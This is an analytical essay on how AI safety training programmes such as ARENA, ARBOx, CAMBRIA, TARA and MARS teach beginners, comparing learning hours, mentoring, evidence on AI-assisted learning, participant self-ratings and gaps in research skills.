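*deco's quick takes* shows how hard the pace can be. The writer, an experienced software developer who had an AI system edit the account, prepared for a week and then joined 19 other people in Oxford. Often the weaker partner in a pair, deco struggled to remember basic PyTorch. The stronger partners were patient, and deco found it far more useful to have someone explain a concept than to struggle alone. But gaps in PyTorch and linear algebra remained, and deco spent the next four weeks reviewing the fundamentals instead of moving on. A week of preparation may be too short for people who never learned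 the material, though it may be enough for those who only need to refresh it.

### CAMBRIA in Boston

MIT's group and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned a machine-learning bootcamp for January 2023, aimed at students interested in AI safety who had little experience. Their current bootcamp, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment (CAMBRIA), also uses ARENA's material to prepare people to replicate papers.

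The first edition of CAMBRIA lasted three weeks and took 20 people. Most came from leading American universities, but others travelled from Australia, Vietnam and Argentina. The participant from Argentina, who had attended or worked at several similar programmes, reviewed it in *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*. CAMBRIA has since expanded beyond Boston. The *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a public list of AI safety events, includes a three-week New York cohort in July 2026.

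According to the reviewer, participants used almost no AI assistance in the exercises but as much as they liked in the final project. This division is sensible because writing a training loop by hand shows students whether they understand it, and a project lasting only a few days leaves little time for typing routine code. The reviewer said working without AI gave them a stronger sense of owning what they built.

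The reviewer also liked that participants' experience varied widely, because they could teach each other tricks and ask basic questions. Some participants in the Australian programme had found such differences frustrating. CAMBRIA's participants may have coped better because they were all strong in something, but one enthusiastic review isn't enough evidence to tell.

Even with an extra week, the reviewer found it easy to lose sight of the main idea in the details of the code, and thought the final project was too short. They suggested cutting some exercises and adding review sessions. Organisers of a two-week course have even more reason to do both, since each exercise they keep takes time from the project.

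### How many hours each format provides

A programme's length in days is a poor guide to how much time people spend learning. An ARENA day runs from 10:00 to 18:00, but a former teaching assistant estimates that it has only 5.5 to 6.5 hours of work after breaks. If ARBOx has similar days, its ten weekdays provide 55 to 65 hours of work, rather than the 80 in ten eight-hour days.

| Format | Assumptions | Learning hours | What fits |
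|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week reading group | Two-hour meetings, plus up to two hours of reading at home each week | 16–32 | Explaining and criticising about eight papers |
| Weekend workshop | 2 hours on Friday, 7 on Saturday, 4 on Sunday | 13 | One prepared coding exercise, or talks and career advice |
| ARBOx | 10 days of 5.5–6.5 hours | 55–65 | Building a transformer, a guided replication, basic reinforcement learning and a short project |
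| 14-Saturday track | 14 days of 6.5 hours, plus 3 hours 25 minutes of study in each of 11 weeks | 129 | Transformers, interpretability, evaluations and a longer project |
| ARENA | 25 days of 5.5–6.5 hours | 138–163 | All of these topics, more reinforcement learning and a week-long project |

Assuming the same working day, CAMBRIA's three weeks total 83 to 98 hours. ARENA totals 110 to 130 hours without its optional first week.

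These totals leave out evening talks, conversations over dinner and work on projects at home. They could also be too low for people who work late. In an early edition, ARENA aimed to give participants at least 240 hours to think about alignment. Including conversation would change the weekend figure most. The Carnegie Mellon student's Saturday would come to 19 hours if every discussion counted as a lesson.

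The figure for the Saturday track is based on attendance and study times from TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* and excludes an hour for lunch each Saturday. With lunch included, it would be about 143 hours. Before the programme began, its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, expected participants to spend 10 to 15 hours a week on it. In the 11 teaching weeks, they spent about 9.9 hours a week, or 10.9 with lunch, which is near the low end of that range.

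The Saturday track has almost as many hours as ARENA but covers much less. Its participants spent those 9.9 hours on roughly one day of ARENA's material, which people in London study for about six hours. Participants probably spend some of the extra time recalling what they did the previous Saturday. Some of it may also produce better understanding, since participants in London sometimes skip exercises to keep up, but nobody has given both groups the same test.

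People may also learn more per hour in a bootcamp than they would studying alone. ARENA's summer 2026 participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material without supervision, nearly twice as long as the five-week course. This was a guess, and people who have just enjoyed a course may overestimate how much it helped.

The time students spend on their own experiments may matter more for research-level understanding than the total length of the programme. ARBOx's three project days provide about 17 to 20 hours, and the Saturday track's three project sessions provide a similar amount, not counting work at home. ARENA's final week provides 28 to 33 hours. That is enough for one small experiment, but a student who realises on Thursday that Monday's question was a bad one has almost no time to try another.

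## Who guides the learning when no professor does

Professors who supervise research put the material in a sensible order, correct mistakes, judge finished work and introduce students to other researchers. A good supervisor might also spot a bad question early. A student group without a professor still needs someone to do all this, and usually divides the work among members, hired helpers, outside researchers and the writers of public exercises.

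### Dividing up a professor's job

Sequencing is the easiest job to hand over, because someone else has usually done it already. The Harvard and MIT organisers based their 2022 introductory fellowship on a curriculum by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. They acknowledged in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that anything they wrote from scratch would probably have been much worse. They still had to adapt the curriculum, and sometimes gave different sections different readings to see which worked better. ARENA's exercises give technical tracks a similar starting point.

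Correcting mistakes is harder because someone has to notice them. An exercise's built-in tests catch wrong output, and a partner may catch faulty reasoning, but two beginners can share the same misconception. ARENA's participants could call a teaching assistant through a chat service, and several said the assistants were the best part of the course. Participants also liked that the assistants admitted what they did not understand (ARENA), which matters because researchers still dispute some of the results in the exercises.

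Exercises have known answers, but a project needs someone to judge whether its result is sound and new. In Australia, TARA's participants got help with their projects from each other, the organisers and the teaching assistant. Of those who finished, 84% were very or extremely satisfied with this help, though their satisfaction doesn't show that the projects were good. TARA mentions no outside marking.

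Choosing a problem depends on research taste, which beginners have had little chance to develop. Groups can instead rely on mentors who bring their own projects, or on lists of open questions.

Introductions depend heavily on where a group is and whom its organisers know. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups held question-and-answer sessions with five outside researchers and introduced their keenest members to professionals. ARENA had at least two guest speakers a week for most of its summer 2026 course and arranged one-to-one conversations with former participants. TARA's organisers think they did too little of this and would like to add research talks and introductions.

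| Job | Who does it in a student group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Putting material in order | Writers of public courses | Nobody adapts the course to what members know |
| Correcting mistakes | Partners, teaching assistants, built-in tests, AI assistants | The code runs but measures the wrong thing |
| Judging finished work | Members, doctoral students, outside mentors | Members cannot tell whether a result is new |
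| Choosing problems | Mentors, lists of project ideas | Students choose something too large or merely fashionable |
| Introducing students to researchers | Guest speakers, former participants, organisers | A group far from any research centre has few contacts |

### Student-run groups with experts in the room

Groups that run without faculty usually still have experts. In 2022, all but one of the Harvard and MIT facilitators had done research on the topic of the group they led. Most were doctoral students, while others had finished their PhDs or worked full-time as researchers. The organisers had recruited most of them over the summer, before the groups grew. Participants could therefore usually ask hard questions of someone who had worked on the subject, so the groups' success is poor evidence of what undergraduates can teach each other.

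A doctoral student may be better able than a professor to find a bug, perhaps because the student wrote similar code that week. MIT AI Alignment gets some of the same expertise by hiring teaching assistants for ARENA. This is harder for universities without many doctoral students in the field. In a comment on the 2022 update, an organiser from the University of Southern California said that nobody in the new group there had comparable research experience, and asked whether students should lead their own projects, perhaps with an hour a week or less from a senior researcher.

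A Harvard and MIT organiser replied that an hour a week with a mentor would be plenty, but that a group without mentors should teach machine-learning skills before starting a research programme. The organiser thought students were unlikely to get much out of projects they invented themselves, especially if nobody helped to shape them. A badly mentored project could frustrate students so much that they lost interest in the group or in AI safety. The organiser thought teaching machine learning was almost as valuable as running a research programme and much easier to do well.

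The organiser had not compared mentored and unmentored projects. Harvard and MIT's research programme was just over a month old, had perhaps six to ten projects, and had published nothing. The organiser estimated that almost none of the students had done research before and that most of the benefit came from what they learned. Some of the projects came with a warning that they would probably not help alignment.

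The advice is sensible anyway, because coding exercises, unlike research projects, come with a way to check the answer. It could still keep students on exercises for too long, since following instructions doesn't develop research taste. Replicating a paper with one small change is a good intermediate step, because students can check their work against the published result but choose the change themselves.

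Even well-connected groups can run short of mentors. The 2022 organisers expected to have many more members who wanted to do research than people to supervise them.

### Mentors from outside the university

Student groups can recruit mentors from elsewhere. The Mentorship for Alignment Research Students program (MARS) pairs students and professionals with experienced researchers (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025). The 2025 edition began with an intensive week in Cambridge, England, in July and continued remotely until late September. Participants worked about 8 to 15 hours a week, sometimes more, and met weekly with mentors and research managers.

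MARS looks for mentors who already have a well-defined project. Applicants submit a general application, and some also take a coding test or complete a written assignment. They then complete tasks specific to each mentor, and mentors choose their own teams. By the time students join, an experienced researcher has already chosen the project's main question. Students get regular feedback on their work and a contact in the field, but have to correct most everyday mistakes themselves.

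This uses little of the expert's time. MARS offered mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and weekly meetings afterwards. If each meeting lasted an hour and the remote part took 11 weeks, a mentor would have worked about 21 hours and earned about $630. Each student would have worked 88 to 165 hours over the same 11 weeks.

Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) advertised more than 20 projects for the 2026 edition. One, on scalable oversight, uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to determine whether two statements mean the same thing. Several mentors work at universities, including Battista Biggio at the University of Cagliari in Italy, so a student with no AI safety professor on campus may have an academic mentor in another country.

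The organisers say that earlier participants have published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, but not how many did or how much of each paper was the mentor's work. Since mentors supplied the questions and picked the applicants, these publications are better evidence that a mentored team can do research than that mentoring made participants independent researchers. Mentors also vary in experience, because MARS welcomes people new to mentoring.

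### What participants think they could do alone

Two programmes asked people how they would have managed without this help. TARA asked its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete ARENA's curriculum on their own. Their estimates averaged 41.8% but varied widely. Nine people put their chances at 30% or lower, so the other ten must have averaged at least 52%.

This 41.8% can't be fairly compared with TARA's 90% completion rate. The two people who left did not answer the survey, and no comparison group took the course alone. More importantly, TARA left out reinforcement learning, so participants were estimating their chances of completing a longer course than the one they had taken.

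ARENA's figure of 9.6 weeks for studying alone equals the sum of participants' estimates for each topic: 2.6 weeks for fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. It therefore seems to cover the four taught weeks but not the final project week. If so, participants thought studying alone would take 2.4 times as long as the taught weeks, rather than just under twice as long as the full five-week programme.

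These are guesses too, and they come from an unusual group. Twelve of the 26 people who finished had or were pursuing doctorates, and ARENA had selected everyone with a coding test and interviews. Undergraduates might need much longer. The guesses also change from one cohort to the next. Participants two editions earlier thought the interpretability week would have taken them 3.5 weeks on their own. The next cohort guessed 3.2 weeks and this one 2.4, even though ARENA had added new material.

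The estimate of 9.6 weeks, at about 30 hours of work a week, comes to about 288 hours. If it is right, an ordinary student who could spare ten hours a week would have to persist for 29 weeks, or most of an academic year.

Neither survey separates the effect of expert help from the effects of having a timetable and learning with others. One ARENA participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all. A student group can provide a room, a fixed time and a partner without any experts. If these account for most of the difference, the lack of a professor matters less than the surveys suggest.

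### Harvard's course

Having a professor does not guarantee much individual attention. In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course with four teaching assistants. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head assistant, reports that of the 274 people who filled in an interest form, about 70 took the course. Roughly half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. To get in, they had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, one of ARENA's newer topics.

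The class met for three hours a week, mostly for guest lectures. Halfway through the course, students replicated one of five suggested papers and added a small variation, such as trying the experiment on a different model. The class then completed about 23 final projects, usually in groups of two to four, and each group wrote a five-to-ten-page paper and presented a poster. Some projects extended a replication, while others took on more open questions, such as how to identify an unknown model by asking it as few questions as possible.

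Every student in the Harvard course had to meet an assistant once about the final project. Most groups chose the head assistant, who had to limit meetings to 30 minutes. The head assistant thought the requirement forced students to prepare and think for themselves. But a MARS participant, with a meeting every week, might get more individual advice than a student in the Harvard course, even though the course had five staff.

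Choosing problems was difficult even with experts available. The head assistant gathered a long list of ideas from other researchers, but only about five projects came from it, and students tended to prefer "flashy" topics from the lectures. Projects also started late, in early November, and papers were due on 3 December. The course offered to reimburse each group about $500 for its final project, though most spent much less.

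Students still asked for more technical depth, including more technical lectures, wider coverage of interpretability and optional exercises. It is unclear how many wanted this, because the request comes from a ChatGPT summary of a survey that 21 of 69 students answered, and the head assistant barely edited the summary. Harvard's official questionnaire received 35 similar responses. Students especially liked the guest lectures, but some wanted more time to question the speakers and challenge their claims.

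A student group could easily copy the course's way of judging work, which is to have students recreate a paper's main figure. The task is demanding, but others can check the result quickly. Students must also add a variation, which makes it harder to succeed by having an AI coding tool rerun the paper's code, although the head assistant suspects that better tools may eventually make the variation too easy as well.

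### Berkeley's reading group

At UC Berkeley, faculty helped organise a reading group with far fewer staff. *AI Interpretability* (2026) lists three organisers: Will Fithian from statistics, Wes Holliday from philosophy and Sean Richardson, a doctoral student in statistics. They scheduled weekly 90-minute meetings from January to May, each on one or two papers. A member would present for 45 minutes before the discussion. Students taking the reading group for credit also had to complete a group project.

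Many student-run groups use a similar format, but the order of the readings here is unusually careful. In the first four weeks, members consider what an interpretability claim means and why anyone would want one, finishing with two essays in which Neel Nanda questions the field's most ambitious goals. They then spend nine weeks on methods. In the fifth week, for example, they read a well-known paper on finding and editing facts in a language model alongside a practical guide to activation patching.

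Later in the term, the UC Berkeley group reads two papers about testing explanations. The first describes causal scrubbing, a method that swaps parts of a model's activations that should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct, then checks whether the model's behaviour is preserved. The second sets out a formal theory of when a simple explanation matches what the network computes. Members read about Anthropic's attempt to explain a much larger model only after these two papers. By then they should be able to ask how strong the evidence is, which is one of the group's stated aims.

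A group that copies this public reading list still lacks the discussion with a statistician and a philosopher. The listed aims focus on evaluating claims and do not include reproducing a result, so even a group led by professors can leave the coding to projects that only some members do. Neither Harvard nor Berkeley compared its students with similar students who had no professor, so the two cases do not show how much difference the faculty made.

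### How much help is useful

Human tutoring can clearly help students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review by Nickow and colleagues that found an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured tutoring programmes, compared with a median of 0.10 in 747 randomised trials of many kinds of educational programmes. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.29 puts the average tutored student ahead of about 61% of untutored students.

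Student groups should not expect the same gain from a teaching assistant who answers occasional questions as from a structured tutoring programme. Too much help may also be harmful. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) summarises two findings, one that favours giving help and one that favours limiting it. People can hold only a little new information in mind at once, so confusing instructions use up attention they need for the lesson. But they often remember material longer when they have to produce answers themselves.

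Both can be true if helpers remove the right difficulties. A teaching assistant should fix a broken software installation, because students didn't join the group to learn how to install software. If a student's induction score is wrong, the assistant might suggest testing the code on an attention pattern whose correct score is known, and let the student find the error.

The pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment on AI and coding, had the same problem. Only 60% of the people working without AI finished, partly because they struggled with Python syntax that had nothing to do with the lesson. The researchers added hints about the syntax, and 22 of 26 finished in the main study. The participants were different, so the hints may not explain all of the improvement.

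### Learning to code with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is an obvious substitute for a teaching assistant because it is available at any hour. In the main study of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

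The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of the available points. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI would beat about 77% of those with it. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

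Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
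| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious or more able. But the table suggests a risk for student groups. People who kept asking AI to fix their code scored lowest and took longest, and many beginners would probably use an assistant this way during a difficult exercise.

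The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that delegating everything teaches people less, but disputes the finding about speed. About half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Without them, he calculates, AI users were 25% faster. He also argues that people who work faster may learn more overall because they complete more tasks:

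total learning = learning per task × number of tasks

In his hypothetical example, people using AI learn 75% as much from each task, so they would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). Working faster could therefore help on a course like ARENA, where people often run out of time before they run out of exercises. It wouldn't help a member who finishes the week's exercise early and does no more.

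Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly professional programmers. The researchers paid them a fixed fee and told them to work as fast as possible, whereas student volunteers have more reason to learn. Bergh and Vassar studied a more similar group, 55 computer science undergraduates who completed three introductory C programming tasks using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the code (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about the tasks afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

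The AI group did not forget significantly faster, so the difference apparently arose while the students were working. Many questions were about details of the programs they had just submitted, and students who wrote less of the code would naturally remember those details less well. The experiment did not test whether the students could write a new program. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI improved the code but made no significant difference to what students retained immediately or a week later.

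### When AI works as a tutor

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.21 higher a week later. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, the average effect was also positive, at 0.19.

This contradicts Shen and Tamkin less than it seems to. Essays and code are different tasks, and most of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes' study had the AI explain things rather than do the work for them. The few who delegated the work had no clear advantage a week later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school mathematics trial in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%.

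Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering people towards explanations, hints or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice reduced the number of questions students pasted into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial in an introductory programming course in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Student groups could easily offer a similar lesson, though it may not make students better at programming.

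An AI assistant that always has an answer may also make people less willing to stay with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, mostly on mathematics and reading, in which people who had used AI did worse without it and gave up more often. This would be a serious handicap in research, where being stuck is normal and nobody may know the answer.

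Some of these experiments used older AI tools. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, while today's coding agents can complete a whole exercise from one instruction. They expect such agents to reduce learning further, because people don't have to work out what to ask. Newer models may also explain things better, so people who use them as tutors might learn more than these studies suggest. None of the experiments tested whether an AI assistant can choose a good research question or judge a finished project. An assistant also cannot draw on personal experience to introduce a student to a future supervisor.

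Organisers who want members to work without AI cannot rely on a rule alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stronger warning. These were paid online workers, who have more reason to cheat than members of a voluntary group. Members' own judgements of whether AI helps them learn are also unreliable. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test score by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9.

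Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but have very different skills. Supervised contests without AI may reveal the difference, though the study was observational. Student groups could run a similar test in the last ten minutes of a session by giving each member a broken copy of that day's code to repair without AI. Debugging is a good skill to test because Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap there.

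## What participants can do afterwards and what they still lack

No student group described here publishes test scores from before and after its course. The closest evidence comes from two surveys of ARENA 8.0, ARENA's eighth London course, which ran in May and June 2026. All 26 people who finished rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), once before the first day and again on the last. ARENA 8.0 ran full-time for five weeks, with experienced teaching assistants and selective admissions, so members of a student group will probably be able to do less after a shorter version.

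The table shows the average ratings that ARENA published. Because someone who starts at 6.6 has less room to improve than someone who starts at 3, the last column gives the share of the possible gain:

share of possible gain = (after − before) / (10 − before)

| Skill | Before | After | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability overall** | 3.7 | 6.3 or 6.4 | 41–43% |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.3 | 7.9 | 63% |
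| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 | 76% |
| **Reinforcement learning overall** | 3.0 | 6.0 | 43% |
| Understanding its core concepts | 4.0 | 8.1 | 68% |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | 69% |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | 66% |
| Adding RLHF to a finished PPO program | 4.6 | 8.5 | 72% |
| **Evaluations overall** | 3.7 | 7.3 | 57% |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | 62% |
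| Building an AI agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | 69% |

In ARENA's reinforcement learning chapter, DQN is the program that estimates rewards and PPO is the one that adjusts probabilities. ARENA gives the final interpretability score as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 later, a difference too small to matter.

ARENA notes that ratings rose more on specific tasks than in whole subjects. This is true of every task when measured as a share of the possible gain, but not always in points, since designing an evaluation rose by 3.1 and evaluations overall by 3.6. Participants left much more confident that they could complete something they had practised than that they knew the field. An organiser who asks only about the exercises will therefore get an overly favourable view of the results.

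### What self-ratings can show

Self-ratings measure participants' confidence but don't show whether they could build a working transformer. Confidence is still useful, because people who think they can build one are more likely to try.

Participants may also misjudge their starting level. On the last day, ARENA asked them how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. Starting ratings that are too low exaggerate how much people learned. If eight of the 26 had rated themselves one point too low and two had rated themselves one point too high, the starting average should have been 6/26, or 0.23 points, higher. That would cut the gain in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to about 2.8, so an error of that size would explain little of the improvement. But this check relies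 on the same people judging themselves again, and it doesn't test their final ratings.

The previous cohort's results give another reason to be cautious about these self-ratings. ARENA's participants in January and February 2026 rated themselves higher than the summer cohort did at both the start and end of the course, going from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations. The summer cohort's lower ratings are surprising because it came from a larger pool of applicants and had more people with or working towards doctorates (12 of 26, up from 7 of 29). ARENA suspects that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. If so, participants judge their skills by different standards, and one person's standard may also change over the five weeks.

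The results are hard to apply elsewhere because the course was selective. ARENA reports in its summary that it made 30 offers to its 571 applicants, but later reports that it selected 35 people, eight of whom could not come. The second figure fits better, because 27 people started. ARENA looked for programming ability and a likely career in AI safety, and eight participants had already worked or done research in the field. Less experienced students would have more to learn but might get stuck more often, so their gains could be larger or smaller.

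Job offers are weak evidence that ARENA helped participants find work, because most came before the course. Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety positions due to start within four months, and all six had their offers before the course began. In an earlier cohort, ARENA counted eight people with confirmed offers, most of which also came before the course. The most direct sign of an effect in summer 2026 is that two people were in hiring processes because they had attended ARENA.

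### Did the course teach them or just choose them?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that alumni success mostly reflects who was admitted. Its author, a former teaching assistant at both ARENA and ARBOx, is now a research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. At least four people went from ARBOx to competitive research fellowships, but the author suspects that all four would have had a very good chance without it, because bootcamps and fellowships select for similar things. The author also asks what ARENA's three extra weeks add if ARBOx's two weeks at Oxford lead to such good placements.

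James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, drew the opposite conclusion from the same four careers. He thinks they suggest that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also mentioned an unpublished analysis in which attending ARENA did affect people close to the admission cut-off, but conceded that this effect might come from the course's reputation rather than from anything they learned there.

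Lester replied that the reputation theory was incomplete at best. ARBOx's participants agreed much more strongly that the course had developed their skills than that it had helped them as a credential. But participants rarely see how selection committees read their applications, so they can't easily judge how much the credential helped. Another commenter noted that some people take ARENA after MATS, when they already have an impressive credential and presumably want the skills. The critic answered that taking the courses in that order might even look odd to an employer.

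Invented numbers show how much selection can distort the picture. Suppose 400 people apply to a bootcamp. A hundred are strong applicants, who each have a 50% chance of winning a fellowship without the course, and the other 300 have a 5% chance. The bootcamp admits 25 strong applicants, and its teaching raises their chance to 60%. Of the 375 people it rejects, about 52 or 53 win fellowships anyway, or 14%. In percentage points:

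gap between alumni and rejected applicants = effect of the course + effect of selection

60 − 14 = (60 − 50) + (50 − 14)

46 = 10 + 36

Someone who compared alumni with rejected applicants would credit the bootcamp with 46 points when it had added only 10.

A lottery among equally qualified applicants would remove the effect of selection, but a small programme could not run one quickly. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level. ARENA takes roughly 75 people a year, so admitting that many would take about five years. Lottery winners could also put ARENA on their applications, so the result would still combine the effects of skill and reputation.

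A practical test would avoid that problem, as long as the examiner didn't know who had taken the course. It would also need fewer people, about 63 in each group if the course raised scores by half a standard deviation. The critic's research sprints might also help, since participants would have to share their results and other programmes could judge the work directly.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than the proposal's title suggests. The critic accepted that taking ARENA is better than not taking it. Hindmarch expected sprints to be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but doubted that enough applicants would learn it on their own. One commenter calculated that someone completing a notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The critic thought people could skim many of the notebooks and still get most of the benefit.

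Both sides agreed that nobody can confidently say what ARENA's participants would have achieved in four weeks of sprints. The organisers' position is more convincing for student groups, because the critic had in mind people already halfway to a research job. Lester's suggestion of sprints as the next step after a course suits beginners better.

### When to stop reading and start research

The critic relies mainly on Neel Nanda, who told newcomers to interpretability in 2025 to learn the bare minimum and pick up the rest by doing research. He allows at most a month (about 200 working hours) for the basics, and thinks people with academic habits often make the mistake of reading for months before writing any code. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Later projects should run for a week or two, after which he says people should drop the idea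 unless it looks truly promising.

This supports holding research sprints after participants have learned the basics. Nanda recommends ARENA's exercise on building a transformer, and the whole London course takes 138 to 163 hours, which is within his time limit.

A student with ten free hours a week would need 20 weeks to reach 200 hours, so a campus group can't follow the same schedule. It could still keep the proportions by spending at least half as much time on small projects as on the basics. Columbia's 36-hour track would then be followed by 18 to 36 hours of projects. Nanda calls his advice highly opinionated, and it works best in fields where an experiment takes minutes. A debate experiment with several commercial models may need more planning.

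### Choosing a question

Exercises give participants almost no practice in choosing what to study, and more weeks of the same exercises would not help. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that the writer of an exercise has already replicated the result before any student opens the notebook.

Participants also need time to learn which questions are good, because they learn this by seeing how their choices turn out. In *My research process*, Nanda warns that research taste takes a long time to develop. Two to four weeks of his throwaway projects would give someone two to twenty chances to learn from a choice, compared with one in a course with a single final project. He advises beginners not to worry about taste yet, and to borrow a question from a mentor or slightly extend a published paper.

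He also warns that new researchers tend to become confident in their ideas before they learn to recognise bad ones. A reading group could practise judging ideas using older papers. Members would read one from 2023, write down which follow-up experiment they would run and what they expect it to find, then look for a later paper that tried something similar. This would take an evening instead of a month, though published papers include few failed ideas.

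### Baselines and controls

A baseline is the result that a new method has to beat, and it is easy to see why some ARENA participants wanted more guidance on choosing one. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 evaluation questions correctly and another answers 62. If the two models answered separate random samples of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.13

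The difference is 8 points and the margin of error is 13, so the second model could easily be just as good. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question might show whether one is better. A student has to know about these choices before collecting the data.

Unfair baselines are harder to spot than small samples. Most machine-learning methods depend on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the programmer chooses before training. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* points out that participants mostly use the settings in the notebook because they have no time to tune them. A researcher who tries ten learning rates for a new method and only one for the baseline has probably given the new method an advantage.

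The format causes most of this gap in experimental design, because the exercise writer has already chosen what to compare. Nanda says he is not sure how to teach experimental design except through experience, though he recommends studying what makes the experiments in admired papers clever. Organisers could also remove the control condition from an exercise and ask each pair to design one before seeing the original control.

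### Debugging without a prepared solution

ARENA's notebooks come with tests and solutions, which makes sense for a course but removes the hardest part of debugging. When an exercise fails to produce the expected effect, the student knows there is a mistake because somebody else has already found the effect, whereas in research the effect may not exist.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and there is a 30% chance that the code contains a bug that would hide the effect. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the effect exists anyway is:

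(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23%

If careful testing lowers the chance of such a bug to 5%, the same calculation gives just under 5%. Students who abandon ideas after one failed run of untested code will therefore throw away many good ones.

Researchers can check their code with a positive control by first running it on a case where the effect must appear. Someone searching for a circuit in an unfamiliar model could check that the same code finds the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

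The critic lists other practical skills that ARENA has little time to teach, including collecting and cleaning data, choosing graphics processors and managing a computing cluster. A longer course could teach these, but learning to doubt a result when no answer key exists requires a different kind of task.

### Mathematical depth

Participants in ARENA 8.0 roughly doubled their rating for the core concepts of reinforcement learning, including the Bellman equation. For a simple environment where each action has a fixed result, the equation is:

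Q(s, a) = r + γ × (largest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. The action brings an immediate reward r and leads to situation s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A DQN agent adjusts its estimates until Q(s, a) is nearly equal to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′.

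A student can write that program without knowing why the method works. If the program stores a separate value for every situation and action, and updates all of them together, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, because changing one estimate also changes others. When training becomes unstable, a student who has seen the proof knows to look for this effect, but one who has only completed the exercise may just keep changing the learning rate.

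Lack of time is the main cause of this gap. ARENA covers reinforcement learning in one week, or about 30 hours. One participant praised the assistants for patiently going over the mathematics "again and again", but a fixed timetable doesn't leave time to do that for every topic. The gap matters less for patching attention heads, which takes little more than linear algebra, than for checking a proof about debate, which requires complexity theory.

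### Writing up results

Nanda thinks researchers often first understand what their project was about, or notice an experiment they forgot, when they write it up. He suggests choosing one to three claims, setting out the evidence for each, and building the paper around them. Participants who stop at a working notebook never have to do this.

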